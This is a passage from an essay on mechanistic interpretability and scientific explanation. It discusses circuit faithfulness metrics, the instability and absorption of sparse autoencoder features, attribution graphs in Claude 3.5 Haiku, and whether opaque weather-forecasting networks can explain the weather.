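The 87% figure for the whole circuit also depends on how one removes the rest of the model. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, repeated the test with small changes. The score fell when they replaced activations with those from one random sentence instead of an average, and when they removed heads at every word instead of only outside the positions that the circuit specifies. It rose considerably when they cut the connections between heads instead of removing whole heads. The version that best matches the original hypothesis gave a median well above 100%, so the circuit favoured the right name more strongly than the complete model did.

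The score also depends on how the results are averaged. If the preference is 4 in the model and 3 in the circuit for one sentence, and 0.5 and 1 for another, dividing the circuit's average by the model's gives 89%, but averaging the two percentages gives 138%. Wang and colleagues used the first method. Miller and colleagues also found wide variation between sentences, with a few scores in the tens of thousands of per cent. The circuit therefore matches the model on average but not on many single sentences, which is a problem for anyone who wants to explain one output.

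Some of the disagreement is harmless, because different ablations can test explanations of different things. Miller and colleagues point out that setting a head's output to zero also destroys the information that a name should come next, whereas mean ablation keeps it. Zero ablation is therefore suited to explaining why the model wrote "Mary" at all, and mean ablation to explaining why it preferred "Mary" to "John". The researchers confirmed this on tiny networks whose correct circuits they knew. Three automatic methods had seemed to make mistakes on these networks, but they recovered the circuits perfectly once the researchers defined "correct" using the same kind of ablation as the methods.

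That doesn't justify all the variation, because some ablations do more than remove a signal. Suppose a component's activation is 5 for true statements and 3 for false ones. For a true statement, setting it to 4 removes the signal and setting it to 3 reverses it. Setting it to 0 moves it four times as far from the midpoint as an ordinary false statement would. Ahmad and colleagues show that the usual methods change the activation by a different amount for each sentence, and that the researcher doesn't choose the amount.

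A circuit can also score high on faithfulness without the backup heads. Wang and colleagues compared their circuit with a simpler one that lacked the backup and negative heads. The simpler circuit came within 0.1 of the whole model's preference, while the full circuit missed by 0.46. As with the XOR networks, more than one circuit fits. To choose between them, they removed the same heads from the circuit and the model and checked whether the two still agreed. The full circuit did better than the simpler one when they removed heads at random or a group at a time.

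### Present, but not additive

The name movers are causes of the model's preference for "Mary", even though removing them barely reduces that preference. They attend to the right name, copy it, and have a large direct effect when the other heads cannot react. The loss is small because other heads change what they do in the damaged model and make up for most of it. Similarly, Suzy's rock broke the bottle even though Billy's was on its way and would have broken it otherwise.

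In this circuit, we can't give each cause its own share of the output and add the shares to get the total. Gong and colleagues show that including interactions always restores the sum. In the example with A and B, the joint effect of 3 consists of 0.5 for A, 0 for B and 2.5 for the pair. But three name movers and eight backups have 2,036 possible interactions in addition to their 11 separate effects. If most of these interactions matter and follow no pattern, the explanation is no longer short, even though the causes are real.

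A rule can sometimes replace such a list. The rule "copy the remaining name, unless an earlier head has already done so" covers both A and B, and it predicts what happens when we remove either or both. A similar rule may hold for the name movers and many of their backups, but it does not cover the whole circuit. Wang and colleagues searched for sets of heads whose removal would make the circuit and the model behave differently, and found some that produced a gap of 3.09, or 87% of the original preference. These sets usually mixed heads from several groups and had no apparent simple description.

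## Features in large language models: is there one right set of parts?

The name-completion circuit consists of attention heads, which GPT-2's designers specified before training. A single unit in a language model often responds to several unrelated things, although researchers once hoped that each unit, or each designed part such as an attention head, would have one job. People therefore learn little about why the model wrote a certain word from knowing that a unit was on. Researchers have instead looked for parts that formed during training, which may be spread over hundreds of units, and have found many that are easy to understand. However, two searches of the same network often return different parts, and it is then unclear which of them explain an output.

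### Three features in two numbers

One explanation for the confusing units is superposition, as described in *A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues, 2024). On this account, a network represents each feature as a direction in the space of activations, and it fits in far more features than it has units by letting the directions overlap slightly.

Suppose a network has only two numbers in which to record whether a text is in Hebrew, is a DNA sequence, or is legal language. It could use three directions, 120 degrees apart:

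| Feature | First number | Second number |
|---|---|---|
| Hebrew | 1 | 0 |
| DNA | −0.5 | 0.87 |
| Legal | −0.5 | −0.87 |

The network reads a feature by multiplying the two stored numbers by that feature's own pair and adding the products. For an ordinary Hebrew text it stores 1 and 0. The reading for Hebrew is then 1, and the readings for DNA and legal language are both −0.5. A unit that replaces negative sums with zero turns those two readings into 0. For a Hebrew contract, the Hebrew and legal pairs add up to 0.5 and −0.87. The readings are 0.5 for both Hebrew and legal language and −1 for DNA, so they still show which two features are present, though the signal is weaker. If all three features were present, their pairs would cancel out and the network would store 0 and 0, as it does when none is present. The arrangement works only because these features rarely occur together.

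Neither number has a meaning of its own, since the first depends on all three features and the second goes up for DNA and down for legal language. But each feature is still well defined, and someone who knew the three directions could explain the network in terms of them.

Larger networks have much more room for features. GPT-2 small keeps a running total of 768 numbers for each word, and two random directions in a space of that size are typically within about two degrees of perpendicular. A great many features could therefore share that space with little interference. Finding their directions is hard because nobody knows in advance what the features are.

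### Rewriting activations with a dictionary

A sparse autoencoder is a small separate network that searches for such directions. Researchers train it on activations they have recorded from the language model. It builds up a dictionary of directions and learns to describe each list of activations as a sum of a few of them. If *x* is the list of activations, the autoencoder first computes a strength for every entry in the dictionary,

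*f* = σ(*W*ₑ*x* + *b*ₑ)

where *W*ₑ and *b*ₑ are weights and constants that it learns, and σ sets most of the strengths to zero. It then adds up the entries' directions *d*₁ to *d*ₘ in those proportions:

*x̂* = *f*₁*d*₁ + *f*₂*d*₂ + … + *f*ₘ*d*ₘ + *b*

Training makes the following loss as small as possible:

loss = |*x* − *x̂*|² + *λS*(*f*)

The first term is the squared distance between the original activations and the reconstruction. In the second term, *S* penalises descriptions that use many entries, often by adding up the strengths, and *λ* sets the weight of this penalty. Some versions, called TopK, keep only the *k* largest strengths.

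The loss does not measure meaning, so researchers learn what an entry stands for by looking at the texts that activate it. *A Mechanistic Explanatory Strategy for XAI* (Rabiza, 2024) describes the study that made the method popular, published in 2023 by Trenton Bricken and colleagues at Anthropic. They rewrote a layer of 512 units as more than 4,000 entries, including ones for Hebrew text, DNA sequences and legal language. A human evaluator who did not know which were entries and which were units found the entries much easier to interpret.

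That is good evidence that the entries are meaningful to people, but weaker evidence that the network uses them. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues, 2026) cites work by Heap and colleagues, who trained sparse autoencoders on language models with random weights. Such models have learned nothing, yet programs that write descriptions of entries still produced plausible ones.

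A dictionary also leaves something out. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, trained dictionaries of different sizes on the running total at one layer of GPT-2 small. These are four of them:

| Entries in the dictionary | Active at once, on average | Squared error | Loss recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| 768 | 35 | 2.72 | 91.5% |
| 3,072 | 42 | 1.89 | 95.5% |
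| 12,288 | 44 | 1.46 | 97.1% |
| 49,152 | 42 | 1.21 | 97.8% |

The last column shows how well the model predicts the next word when the reconstruction replaces its real activations. A score of 100% would mean no damage, and 0% would mean as much damage as replacing the activations with zeros. Since zeros at this point in the network wipe out nearly everything the model has computed, even a rough reconstruction scores well. If the model's loss were 3 with the real activations and 10 with zeros, recovering 97.8% would leave a loss of 3.15, and the right next word would typically get about 14% less probability. Each fourfold increase in dictionary size helps less than the one before. The first reduces the squared error by 31%, the next by 23% and the last by 17%.

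When researchers test single entries, they often add the remainder back, as Chanin and colleagues did, so that the model behaves normally. This is sensible for an experiment, but an explanation of the output then consists of about 42 interpretable items and one large item, the remainder, that nobody can interpret.

### Larger dictionaries split and combine

Leask and colleagues asked whether sparse autoencoders find what they call canonical units, a set of parts that is unique, complete and atomic, meaning that the parts do not divide into smaller ones. Earlier work had found that entries in an autoencoder's dictionary split as the dictionary grows. For instance, a small dictionary may have one entry for mathematics where a larger one has separate entries for algebra and geometry.

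Splitting alone would not be a serious problem, because the larger dictionary might just be a more detailed version of the smaller one. To test this, Leask and colleagues moved entries from larger dictionaries into smaller ones and checked whether the reconstruction improved. They compared the entries' directions by cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones. Adding entries with a similarity below 0.7 to everything in the smaller dictionary tended to improve the reconstruction, so those entries carried new information. Adding entries with a similarity above 0.7 to an existing entry tended to make it worse, because the dictionary then contained the same information twice, so the researchers had to replace the existing entries instead.

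Of the 1,536 entries in one dictionary, 657 had no close counterpart in the dictionary half its size. One of these 657 responds to the phrase "make sure", which the smaller dictionary largely failed to capture even coarsely. Where that entry was active, the smaller dictionary's error rose from 2.70 to 3.29, while the larger one's rose only from 2.23 to 2.52.

This suggests using a bigger dictionary, but bigger dictionaries have a different fault, which Leask and colleagues illustrate with coloured shapes. Suppose a network represents three colours and three shapes separately. A dictionary of six entries can describe a blue square with two of them, "blue" and "square". A dictionary of nine can have an entry for each combination, so it needs only one. Suppose also that the penalty is *λ* times the sum of the strengths, and that the directions for blue and square are perpendicular and have length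 1. Using both at strength 1 gives a penalty of 2*λ*. A single "blue square" direction of length 1, halfway between them, needs a strength of about 1.41, which gives a penalty of about 1.41*λ*. Both descriptions are exact, so training favours the combination for its lower penalty, even though the network represents colour and shape separately.

To see whether this happens in practice, they trained a second sparse autoencoder on the directions of the 49,152 entries in their largest listed dictionary. It described each direction using about four of 2,304 more basic ones. The entry for Albert Einstein combined directions for scientists, famous people, Germany, astronomy, electricity and words that start with a capital E. Given only descriptions of the basic directions, GPT-4o mini picked the matching entry out of five 73% of the time, versus 20% by chance. The basic directions also resembled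 the entries of small dictionaries trained directly on GPT-2.

This is fairly strong evidence that many entries are not atomic. But the basic directions account for only 55% of the variation among the entries' directions, so an entry may be more than its ingredients. The rest may be partly noise and partly whatever distinguishes Einstein from other famous German scientists. Still, small dictionaries miss things and large ones contain combinations, so no dictionary size seems to be both complete and atomic. Leask and colleagues recommend choosing the size to suit the task. They are unsure whether canonical units exist, and they studied only two small models.

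### The same data and another random start

Dictionaries of the same size can contain different entries. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained two dictionaries of 32,768 entries on one layer of Pythia 160M, a small language model. Both used the same 8 billion words and word fragments in the same order, and only the random numbers from which training started were different. They then paired each entry in one dictionary with an entry in the other to maximize the average similarity. They counted a pair as shared if its similarity was at least 0.7, both for the directions that detect the feature and for those that reconstruct it.

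Only 42% of the entries were shared. In a larger dictionary of about 131,000 entries, trained on Llama 3 8B, 30% were shared. The threshold is demanding because a cosine similarity of 0.7 requires an angle of at most about 46 degrees, while unrelated directions are nearly perpendicular. Two entries that fall below the threshold may still be related.

Paulo and Belrose then trained seven more dictionaries on Pythia, and about 35% of the entries in a typical one appeared in none of the other eight. If every entry had an independent 42% chance of appearing in each of the others, only about 1% would be missing from all eight. So some entries recur nearly every time, while others hardly ever do.

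Entries that appear in only one dictionary can still make sense. One dictionary had an entry for abbreviated country names in citations of United States Supreme Court cases, and its description predicted well when it would be active. The entry paired with it in the other dictionary responded to characters inside longer words, and the similarity between the two was only 0.10. Someone who had trained only the second dictionary would have had no reason to suspect the first entry existed.

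How much two dictionaries share also depends on the method. The overlap fell as dictionaries grew and rose with longer training. Autoencoders that penalise the sum of the feature strengths overlapped more than TopK autoencoders did, and earlier studies of smaller dictionaries of that type had reported more than 90% overlap for GPT-2. The instability therefore does not come from the network alone. Paulo and Belrose attribute it to the shape of the loss, which has many low points where training can settle.

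Gerasimov and colleagues trained 96 TopK dictionaries of 16,384 entries on GPT-2 and estimated how often each entry reappeared from run to run. The average was about 75%. This is higher than in Pythia, but they used a different model, smaller dictionaries and a looser test that compared only one direction per entry. Many entries reappeared in nearly every run, a smaller group reappeared in almost none, and few were in between.

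The unstable entries were active on 0.18% of words, compared with 0.44% for the stable ones. To allow for this, the researchers removed four unstable entries for every stable one. Removing the stable entries still did far more damage to the reconstruction and to the model's predictions. Descriptions of unstable entries tended to mention word fragments, capital letters and punctuation, while stable entries more often stood for phrases, grammatical roles or broader topics.

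The individual directions of the unstable entries changed from run to run, but together they occupied much the same part of the space each time, so the entries are not just noise. Similarly, one can describe any position in a city by how far it is to the north and east, or by how far it is to the north-east and south-east, and both descriptions are correct. Gerasimov and colleagues think that different runs often produce different axes for the same region in this way. But by their measure, the region has about 60% as many dimensions as the whole space, so knowing that a cause lies inside it doesn't narrow things down much.

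As a partial remedy, they pooled the entries of several runs, removed near-duplicates, and built a new dictionary from the entries that recurred most often. After brief further training, this dictionary reconstructed the activations almost as well as an ordinary one and contained far fewer unstable entries.

Training on more data also makes dictionaries more alike, but slowly. Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, compared dictionaries trained on 5 million to 50 million lists of activations with ones trained on 500 million. For one type of dictionary on the model Gemma 2 2B, training on 5 million lists gave a reconstruction close to that of the full dictionary, but only 2% of the entries closely matched between the two. With 50 million lists, 29% did. Good reconstruction is therefore poor evidence that two dictionaries have found the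 same parts.

Ghosh and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, the entries must eventually agree as the data grow. One condition is that training finds a best possible dictionary, and another is that all the best possible dictionaries contain the same entries. The theorem is useful because it separates these requirements. But the last condition amounts to demanding one right set of parts, so the theorem can't be used to support that demand.

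### The entry that skips "short"

Even an entry that recurs in every run can misdescribe the network. Chanin and colleagues tested this with the task of naming a word's first letter, where answers are easy to check. In a dictionary for Gemma 2 2B, they found an entry that seemed to mean "starts with S". It was active on most words starting with S but not on "short", which the model could spell.

Another entry was active on "short" instead and had taken over the function of the more general main entry. Its direction contained a little of "starts with S". The similarity was only 0.12, about a fifth of the main entry's, but the entry was about five times as strong, so it supplied roughly as much of the S signal. Removing it sharply reduced the model's preference for the letter S. When the researchers first took out the part of its direction that pointed towards "starts with S", removing the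 rest had no significant effect.

The cause is the same preference for brief descriptions that produces blue squares. The word "short" always starts with S, so one entry that covers both facts gives a briefer description than two. Chanin and colleagues reproduced the effect with artificial activations built from four known features. When the features occurred independently, the autoencoder recovered all four perfectly. When one feature occurred only alongside another, the entry for the more general feature switched off whenever the more specific one was present. They found absorption in every language-model dictionary they tested, including hundreds published by other researchers.

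Stability across runs does not rule out absorption. The sparsity penalty favors absorption, so it could recur in run after run, and a dictionary built from the most stable entries might include it. Someone who read the list of active entries for "short" would then wrongly conclude that the model had not registered the first letter. An accurate label for the missing entry would be closer to "starts with S, unless a more specific entry has already covered it", although the obvious label, "starts with S", is meaningful and nearly true.

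A linear probe, trained on words whose first letters the researchers already knew, classified them better than any single dictionary entry did. The network therefore seems to represent "starts with S" as a direction, which the dictionary had divided up badly. This supports the view that networks have parts of their own that a method can identify correctly or incorrectly, at least where people already know what to look for.

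### From Dallas to Austin

A list of active entries at one layer doesn't explain how the model got from a question to an answer. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic tried to trace the whole route in Claude 3.5 Haiku. They used transcoders, relatives of the sparse autoencoder that predict the output of a layer of ordinary units from its input. A transcoder can therefore replace the layer's calculation instead of just describing its result. With these replacements, the researchers could draw an attribution graph for a prompt. Its nodes are the active features, and its arrows show how much each contributed to later ones.

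When asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, the model answers "Austin". In the graph, features for Dallas activate features for Texas. These combine with features for capitals to favour the answer "Austin". A weaker path runs directly from Dallas to Austin, so the model seems to use a shortcut as well as the two-step route. The researchers tested the graph on the original model. When they suppressed the Texas features and put in features for California, the model answered "Sacramento".

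This is much closer than a list of weights to the explanation people want. It has a handful of items, each of which means something, and replacing one changes the answer as the explanation predicts. It also explains a single output of a commercial language model, which is far larger than the addition networks.

Lindsey and colleagues say that their graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that even then they captured only a small fraction of what the model did. Like dictionaries, the graphs contain parts that nobody has interpreted. They also take as given how strongly the model attends to earlier words as it processes each word, so they cannot explain an answer that depends mainly on that attention. The swap independently supports the Texas step despite these limits, but the best examples do not show that most outputs have explanations like this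 one.

"Texas" in this explanation is a group of related features that the researchers assembled by hand. Grouping makes the explanation less sensitive to how the dictionary divides things up. If another training run split Texas into different features, researchers could still collect them into a similar group. But people decide which features belong together, and they may choose a group because it makes a good story.

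### Parts chosen for a purpose

The philosophers Kästner and Crook (2024) argue in *Explaining AI through mechanistic interpretability* that researchers should study complex networks as biologists study organisms. Researchers would use the strategies of decomposition and localization that Bechtel and Richardson described, and revise the proposed parts as evidence comes in. These parts can be any robust patterns, not only units or layers, that sustain the system's behaviour and are relevant to what the investigator wants to know.

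Kästner and Crook's main example is a group of curve detectors in InceptionV1, a network that classifies images. Chris Olah and colleagues traced how early layers detect simple stripes and later layers combine these into lines, then curves. The circuit involves about 50,000 weights, yet its description takes a few sentences. To check the description, they used it to set the weights of an artificial circuit by hand, and that circuit responded to images much as the trained one did. Kästner and Crook consider this a severe test, meaning one that a false description would probably have failed. The addition networks show that different methods can give the same answers, so similar responses alone would not prove the description right. But the researchers had also read the structure off the trained weights and checked the detectors with natural and artificial images.

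Rabiza uses the same example but notes that the circuit accounts for only about 1% of InceptionV1's 5 to 6 million weights. He agrees that mechanistic research starts with hypothetical parts and refines them, but he is less confident about how much it will explain. Large networks often resemble systems that cannot be decomposed, and he suggests that we may be able to explain only small, local mechanisms, as in neuroscience. Kästner and Crook reply to this kind of worry that we can find out how decomposable a given network is only by trying to decompose it. They are right, but this also means that the success with curves does not guarantee that the other 99% of the weights can be explained in the same way.

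*Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues, 2025) gives the most direct reply to the findings on dictionaries. It argues that feature splitting looks like a failure only if we assume that a network has one true decomposition. Biologists explain things at the level of ecosystems, organs, cells and molecules without asking which level is the real one. A neuron's firing can be a simple step in one explanation and have its own mechanism, involving ion channels, in another. The paper argues that we should judge a decomposition by how well it supports understanding, prediction and intervention for the purpose at hand.

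They also point out that "feature" is ambiguous. It can mean something inside the network, such as a direction, or something in the world that the network represents, such as the Golden Gate Bridge. Philosophers call these the vehicle and the content of a representation. The distinction helps because two dictionaries might have different vehicles but the same contents. One could encode Texas in a single direction and the other in four, and both would support the explanation that the model got to Austin by way of Texas.

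### Credit that depends on the dictionary

This reply works well for splitting. Chanin and colleagues describe a dictionary with separate entries for words that start with a capital L and words that start with a small l. This is compatible with a dictionary that has one entry for both, just as a street map is compatible with a district map. Someone who wants to know why the model named the letter L can use the coarser dictionary, while someone studying capital letters needs the finer one.

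Appealing to purpose doesn't help with absorption, where the problem is a false description. The "starts with S" entry doesn't track all the words that start with S, whatever purpose the description serves. Mechanists can easily accept this, since they expect to revise the parts they propose when an experiment contradicts them.

Differences that come from random starts are harder to account for, because everything that could reflect a purpose stays the same, including the model, the data, the method and the size of the dictionary. The resulting dictionaries can also differ in more than detail, as the entry for Supreme Court citations shows. Williams and colleagues would prefer the more useful dictionary, but the two may be equally useful. Ghosh and colleagues found that dictionaries with few closely matching entries often did about equally well on practical tests.

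A small calculation shows what is at stake. Suppose that two of the network's numbers are 3 and 1, and that the score of an answer is the first minus the second, which is 2. Two dictionaries describe the same pair of numbers exactly:

| Dictionary | Entry | Strength | Effect on the score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 0) | 3 | +3 |
| A | (0, 1) | 1 | −1 |
| B | (1, 1) | 2 | 0 |
| B | (1, −1) | 1 | +2 |

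In dictionary A, one entry counts for the answer and the other counts against it, while in dictionary B, one entry contributes the whole total and the other contributes nothing. Both accounts use two entries and give the right total. With sensible labels, either would look like a complete explanation. Over many inputs, the penalty might favour one of them. Where it doesn't, the random start may determine whether the explanation includes something that counted against the answer.

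The choice between dictionaries matters more than the choice between axes in physics. To explain why a block slides down a slope, physicists divide its weight into one part along the slope and another pressing into it. They could use vertical and horizontal axes instead, and nobody asks which axes are the real ones. Physicists can convert exactly from one set of axes to the other. Two trained dictionaries don't allow this, because they leave out different remainders and have many entries without a counterpart. Physicists also don't treat the two parts of the block's weight as separate causes, one of which might have been missing. Researchers do treat dictionary entries that way when they say that the model wrote a word because a certain feature was active.

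In their reply, the mechanists give up the claim that there is one right set of parts, and they don't replace it. Within one dictionary, the parts can still be told apart, since anyone can name an entry, remove it and measure the effect. But the result depends on the dictionary as well as the network. For example, "The entry (0, 1) opposed the answer" is true given dictionary A and has no counterpart in B.

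This qualification makes little difference for the many features that turn up in nearly every run, because the choice of run hardly affects the credit they get. Gerasimov and colleagues found that such features account for most of what matters for the model's predictions. Because of absorption, recurrence isn't enough, so one would also want an intervention that doesn't rely on the dictionary's own labels. The Texas features pass a test of this kind, since replacing them changed the answer to the capital of another state. The case would be stronger if the same swap, using Texas features from a second set of transcoders trained from another random start, again produced "Sacramento".

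## Weather-forecasting networks: can an opaque model explain the weather?

The Texas features help explain why Claude answered "Austin", but not why Austin is the capital of Texas. Scientists often use networks to study something other than the network, and then what needs explaining is a fact about the world. Weather forecasting is a good test of whether a network can explain such a fact, because networks now forecast very well, anyone can check the forecasts within days, and physicists already have an explanation of the weather to compare with any explanation drawn from the networks.

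### Forecasting with and without equations

A conventional forecasting program divides the atmosphere into boxes and records the temperature, pressure, humidity and wind in each. It works out how these will change over the next few minutes, and repeats this until it reaches the time of the forecast. It calculates the changes from physical laws, chiefly the Navier–Stokes equations, which apply Newton's laws of motion to fluids. For example, if the pressure near the ground falls by 1 hectopascal over 100 km, the air speeds up by about 0.0008 metres per second every second. If nothing else acts on the air, the wind is half a metre per second faster after ten minutes. Simpler formulas approximate the effects of clouds and other things smaller than a box.

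A learned model does not use the equations of conventional weather models. In *Digging deeper with deep learning?*, Beisbart describes networks that Weyn and colleagues trained in 2021 to predict four variables, such as the temperature two metres above the ground, across the whole globe. The input was the same kind of data from two earlier times, plus some information about terrain and sunlight. The combined forecasts of 32 such networks were only slightly worse than those of a leading conventional model at the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts. By 2025, networks by Price and colleagues, which Beisbart also cites, had outperformed conventional models.

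Beisbart finds it astonishing that Weyn and colleagues used almost no scientific knowledge of the weather to build their networks. The design does use almost none, but some physics enters through the training data. Forecasting networks usually learn from reanalyses, which are records of past weather that meteorologists produce by combining observations with a physical model.

### Three networks that are equally opaque

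Suppose a neural network correctly forecasts a thunderstorm over Bern. The forecaster who ran it may still not understand why the storm occurred. Sullivan (2022), in *Understanding from Machine Learning Models*, argues that such understanding is limited mainly by a lack of evidence connecting the model to the phenomenon, which she calls "link uncertainty", rather than by our inability to understand the network.

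Her first example is a model of segregation rather than a neural network. In 1971 the economist Thomas Schelling put two kinds of coin on a checkerboard and moved any coin if more than 70% of its neighbours were of the other kind. A coin with eight neighbours would stay put even if five of them were different, yet the board ended up segregated. This showed how segregation could arise from mild preferences alone, which philosophers call a how-possibly explanation. It did not show how any real city became segregated, which would be a how-actually explanation. Everyone could follow Schelling's rule from the start, but it took about twenty years for researchers to find evidence that such preferences influence where people really move.

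Sullivan compares three networks that she considers equally opaque. One detects melanoma from photographs, and doctors have extensive evidence that a mole's appearance indicates cancer. Another, Deep Patient, predicts 78 medical conditions from health records. It did surprisingly badly on uncomplicated diabetes, perhaps because doctors test for diabetes at routine check-ups, so having had the test does little to predict who will develop it. This suggests that the network relies partly on doctors' decisions rather than on the causes of disease. The third network predicts people's sexual orientation from dating-site photographs. Its makers thought its success supported a theory about hormones before birth, but it also responded to grooming and to how people pose. Sullivan holds that we can learn a good deal from the first network about the phenomenon it predicts, less from the second and almost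 nothing from the third, and opacity can't explain the difference because all three are equally opaque.

The comparison shows that opacity isn't the only thing that matters. But the evidence in the melanoma case is about moles. It doesn't show what this network responds to, which might still be the ruler beside the mole. Sullivan accepts that researchers need some check on this, such as a map of the image regions that most affected the output. She also thinks we could explain very little with a model if we knew only its inputs and outputs. So she claims only that we can do without the details of how a network works. A ragged border is also a sign of melanoma, not a cause, so even a well-supported link may explain why a doctor should remove a mole but not why the mole is malignant.

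People constantly test the forecasts of weather networks, and the networks' inputs, such as today's temperature and pressure, are among the causes of tomorrow's weather. If Sullivan is right, these networks should be among the best candidates for providing understanding.

### The forecast as an argument

Beisbart thinks that even a strong link is not enough. To see what a forecast might explain, he turns it into an argument, which for the storm over Bern would go roughly like this:

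1. At six this morning, the temperature, pressure and other inputs had certain values.
2. The later state of the atmosphere depends on its earlier state in the way the network computes.
3. So this afternoon the temperature, pressure and other outputs will have certain values.

The argument resembles the deduction Erasmus and colleagues proposed for the mammogram network, but they used the weights only to describe the network. Here the second premise is a claim about the atmosphere, and strictly speaking a single wrong forecast refutes it. Beisbart sets this problem aside and assumes the network has not failed.

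Beisbart objects that we don't know whether the second premise contains an explanation. It is not a known law, and it doesn't describe a mechanism or identify which inputs were causes. Like the mammogram deduction, it covers too narrow a field to unify much, whereas the Navier–Stokes equations also cover water in a pipe. The premise might combine several assumptions, one of which is a law. But someone who has only trained and run the network cannot tell whether it does, and so cannot accept the explanation, justify it or reason with it. Beisbart concludes that this person typically doesn't understand why the storm occurred.

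Two of Beisbart's supporting points apply equally to conventional forecasts. He says that the network's output is a long list of numbers, much of which has nothing to do with the thunderstorm, but a physical simulation produces the same kind of list. He also doubts that we understand something if we need a computer to draw the inferences, yet nobody can solve the Navier–Stokes equations for the whole globe by hand. The simulation differs from the network because its programmers put the laws in, so we know they are among its premises. Beisbart therefore says that opacity in Humphreys's sense is not the difficulty. A simulation can contain a known explanation even if it has far too many steps for anyone to follow.

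Beisbart also complains that Sullivan does not consider how-actually explanations. That seems unfair, since she says that Deep Patient cannot yet give one. She thinks what is missing is evidence about the link between model and world. Beisbart replies that such evidence may not be enough, because we could have excellent evidence that a network tracks correlations in the weather and still not know whether it contains anything that would explain them.

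### Planets with and without a law

Two networks that predict the motion of planets support Beisbart on this point. In 2023, Lemos and colleagues trained one on observations of the solar system, then searched for a simple formula that matched what it computed internally. They recovered Newton's law of gravitation. The other, a transformer trained on simulated orbits, could predict the planets' movements but failed to uncover the laws behind them, according to The Transmitter's *Can AI do neuroscience without understanding?* So we can't tell from accurate predictions alone whether a network has found a law.

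Beisbart points out that Lemos and colleagues had built a great deal of physics into their network. They made its connections represent forces between pairs of bodies and built in Newton's second and third laws. Beisbart calls this "explanation in, explanation out". The network still had to learn how the force depends on mass and distance, but the researchers knew where in the network to look for that relationship. The designers of a standard weather network don't set aside any part of it to represent a force.

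Duede (2023), in *The Representational Status of Deep Learning Models*, argues that we have no good general reason to think that a network's hidden layers represent parts of its target, which for a weather-forecasting network is the atmosphere. The inputs and outputs stand for something because people have assigned them meanings such as "pressure over Bern", but nobody has assigned meanings to the units and weights in between. Duede places models on a scale from fine-grained, where nearly every part corresponds to something in the target, to highly idealised, where most parts correspond to nothing or distort what they stand for. He concludes that we can treat deep networks at most as highly idealised models.

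Duede argues that the last layer need not represent the world just because each layer represents the one before it. He compares this to a photograph of a painting of an orchard, which keeps much of the information about the orchard but is a picture of the painting. He also argues that if the network represents the world in a distributed way, like the network that stored sixteen facts, a unit is less likely to have a fixed meaning, since retraining the network can change what every unit contributes.

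An idealised model can still explain a real system. Duede's example is the lattice gas, in which imaginary particles hop between points on a grid and bounce off one another according to simple rules. Real fluids contain no grid, but the model reproduces their large-scale flow. Physicists can explain why. The collisions conserve mass and momentum, as real ones do, and the grid is symmetrical enough for its directions not to matter. For a weather network, nobody can yet say which features it shares with the atmosphere and which are distortions. Calling the network "highly idealised" therefore likens it to models such as the lattice gas without supplying the knowledge that makes the lattice gas useful.

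Duede argues against a general presumption, and evidence about a particular network can override that argument. In the Othello network, altering the activations that stood for one square changed the moves to suit the altered board. Researchers could similarly look for a direction in a weather network's activations that stands for, say, how fast the air is rotating, change it, and see whether the forecast changes as physics predicts. If it did, this would show that the network uses a quantity that also appears in the physical explanation.

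### Does accuracy cost understanding?

Chirimuuta (2020), in *Prediction Versus Understanding in Computationally Enhanced Neuroscience*, argues that scientists lose understanding as they gain predictive accuracy. Her examples are models that take an external state, such as a pattern of light an animal sees or a movement it makes, and calculate a neuron's response. Some researchers reverse the calculation to infer from activity in the motor cortex how a paralysed person wants a robotic arm to move.

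The older models were mostly simple sums. If a visual neuron's response is twice the light in the centre of its field minus the light around it, we can tell without calculating that a brighter centre will raise the response and a brighter surround will lower it. Chirimuuta takes her standard of intelligibility from Henk de Regt, who calls a theory intelligible if scientists can recognise its characteristic consequences without exact calculation. Networks predict the responses far better, but nobody can reason this way with the function they have learned, which lies in their weights. She says that twenty years earlier the best predictive models contributed more to understanding the brain.

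The older models predicted well mainly in artificial experiments. Chirimuuta reports that recordings made during natural viewing and movement suggest far more complicated computations. So part of the apparent loss may be the discovery that the simple sums never described these neurons' normal behavior well. She limits her claim to models of what neurons compute, which are only one use of networks in neuroscience. Kästner and Crook (2023), in *Don't Fear the Bogeyman*, accept that networks are hard to understand but deny that any fundamental trade-off exists.

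In meteorology, the trade-off between accuracy and intelligibility applies to single models more than to the science as a whole. A forecaster can use a network to predict tomorrow's temperatures and still use physical theory to explain why winds circle a low-pressure system. The network would replace the theory only if people stopped working on the theory because they no longer needed it for forecasts.

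Colaço, Poldrack and colleagues argue that the question in their title, *Do DNNs explain the visual system?*, is badly posed, because a model may get some features of a system right and others wrong. For example, a network might capture the order in which the brain processes an image without capturing what happens at each stage. They cite a test of that order by Sexton and Love, who fed brain activity into a network in place of its own activations. Activity from early visual areas reproduced the network's performance only when fed into a late layer, which is evidence against matching layers to brain areas one by one. Similarly, a weather network could be right about which regions influence Bern's weather but wrong about how that influence travels.

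### A faithful account of a reliable model

Oh and Jin (2026) argue in *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models* that an explanation of how a network predicts the weather doesn't explain the weather itself, however reliable the network and however faithful the explanation. We can know that the network's predictions are accurate and that the explanation describes the network correctly, and still not know whether the network works the way the weather does.

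DeGrave and colleagues trained networks to detect a viral infection from chest X-rays. A faithful explanation showed that the networks relied partly on the letters that mark the left or right side of an image. Swapping these letters between a positive and a negative image changed the output far more than swapping random patches of the same size. The images of sick and healthy patients had come from different sources, and the letters were a clue to the source. At new hospitals, the networks' performance fell by about half.

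Testing at new hospitals exposes a misleading clue only if the clue fails there. Oh and Jin therefore imagine a clue that holds wherever anyone can test, such as the way sick patients lie for the X-ray. A network that relies on posture would then make the same predictions as one that relies on the lungs, and adding more ordinary patients would never tell them apart. Someone would have to create a case that does, for instance by imaging every patient in the same position. To design that test, they would already need to know something about the disease.

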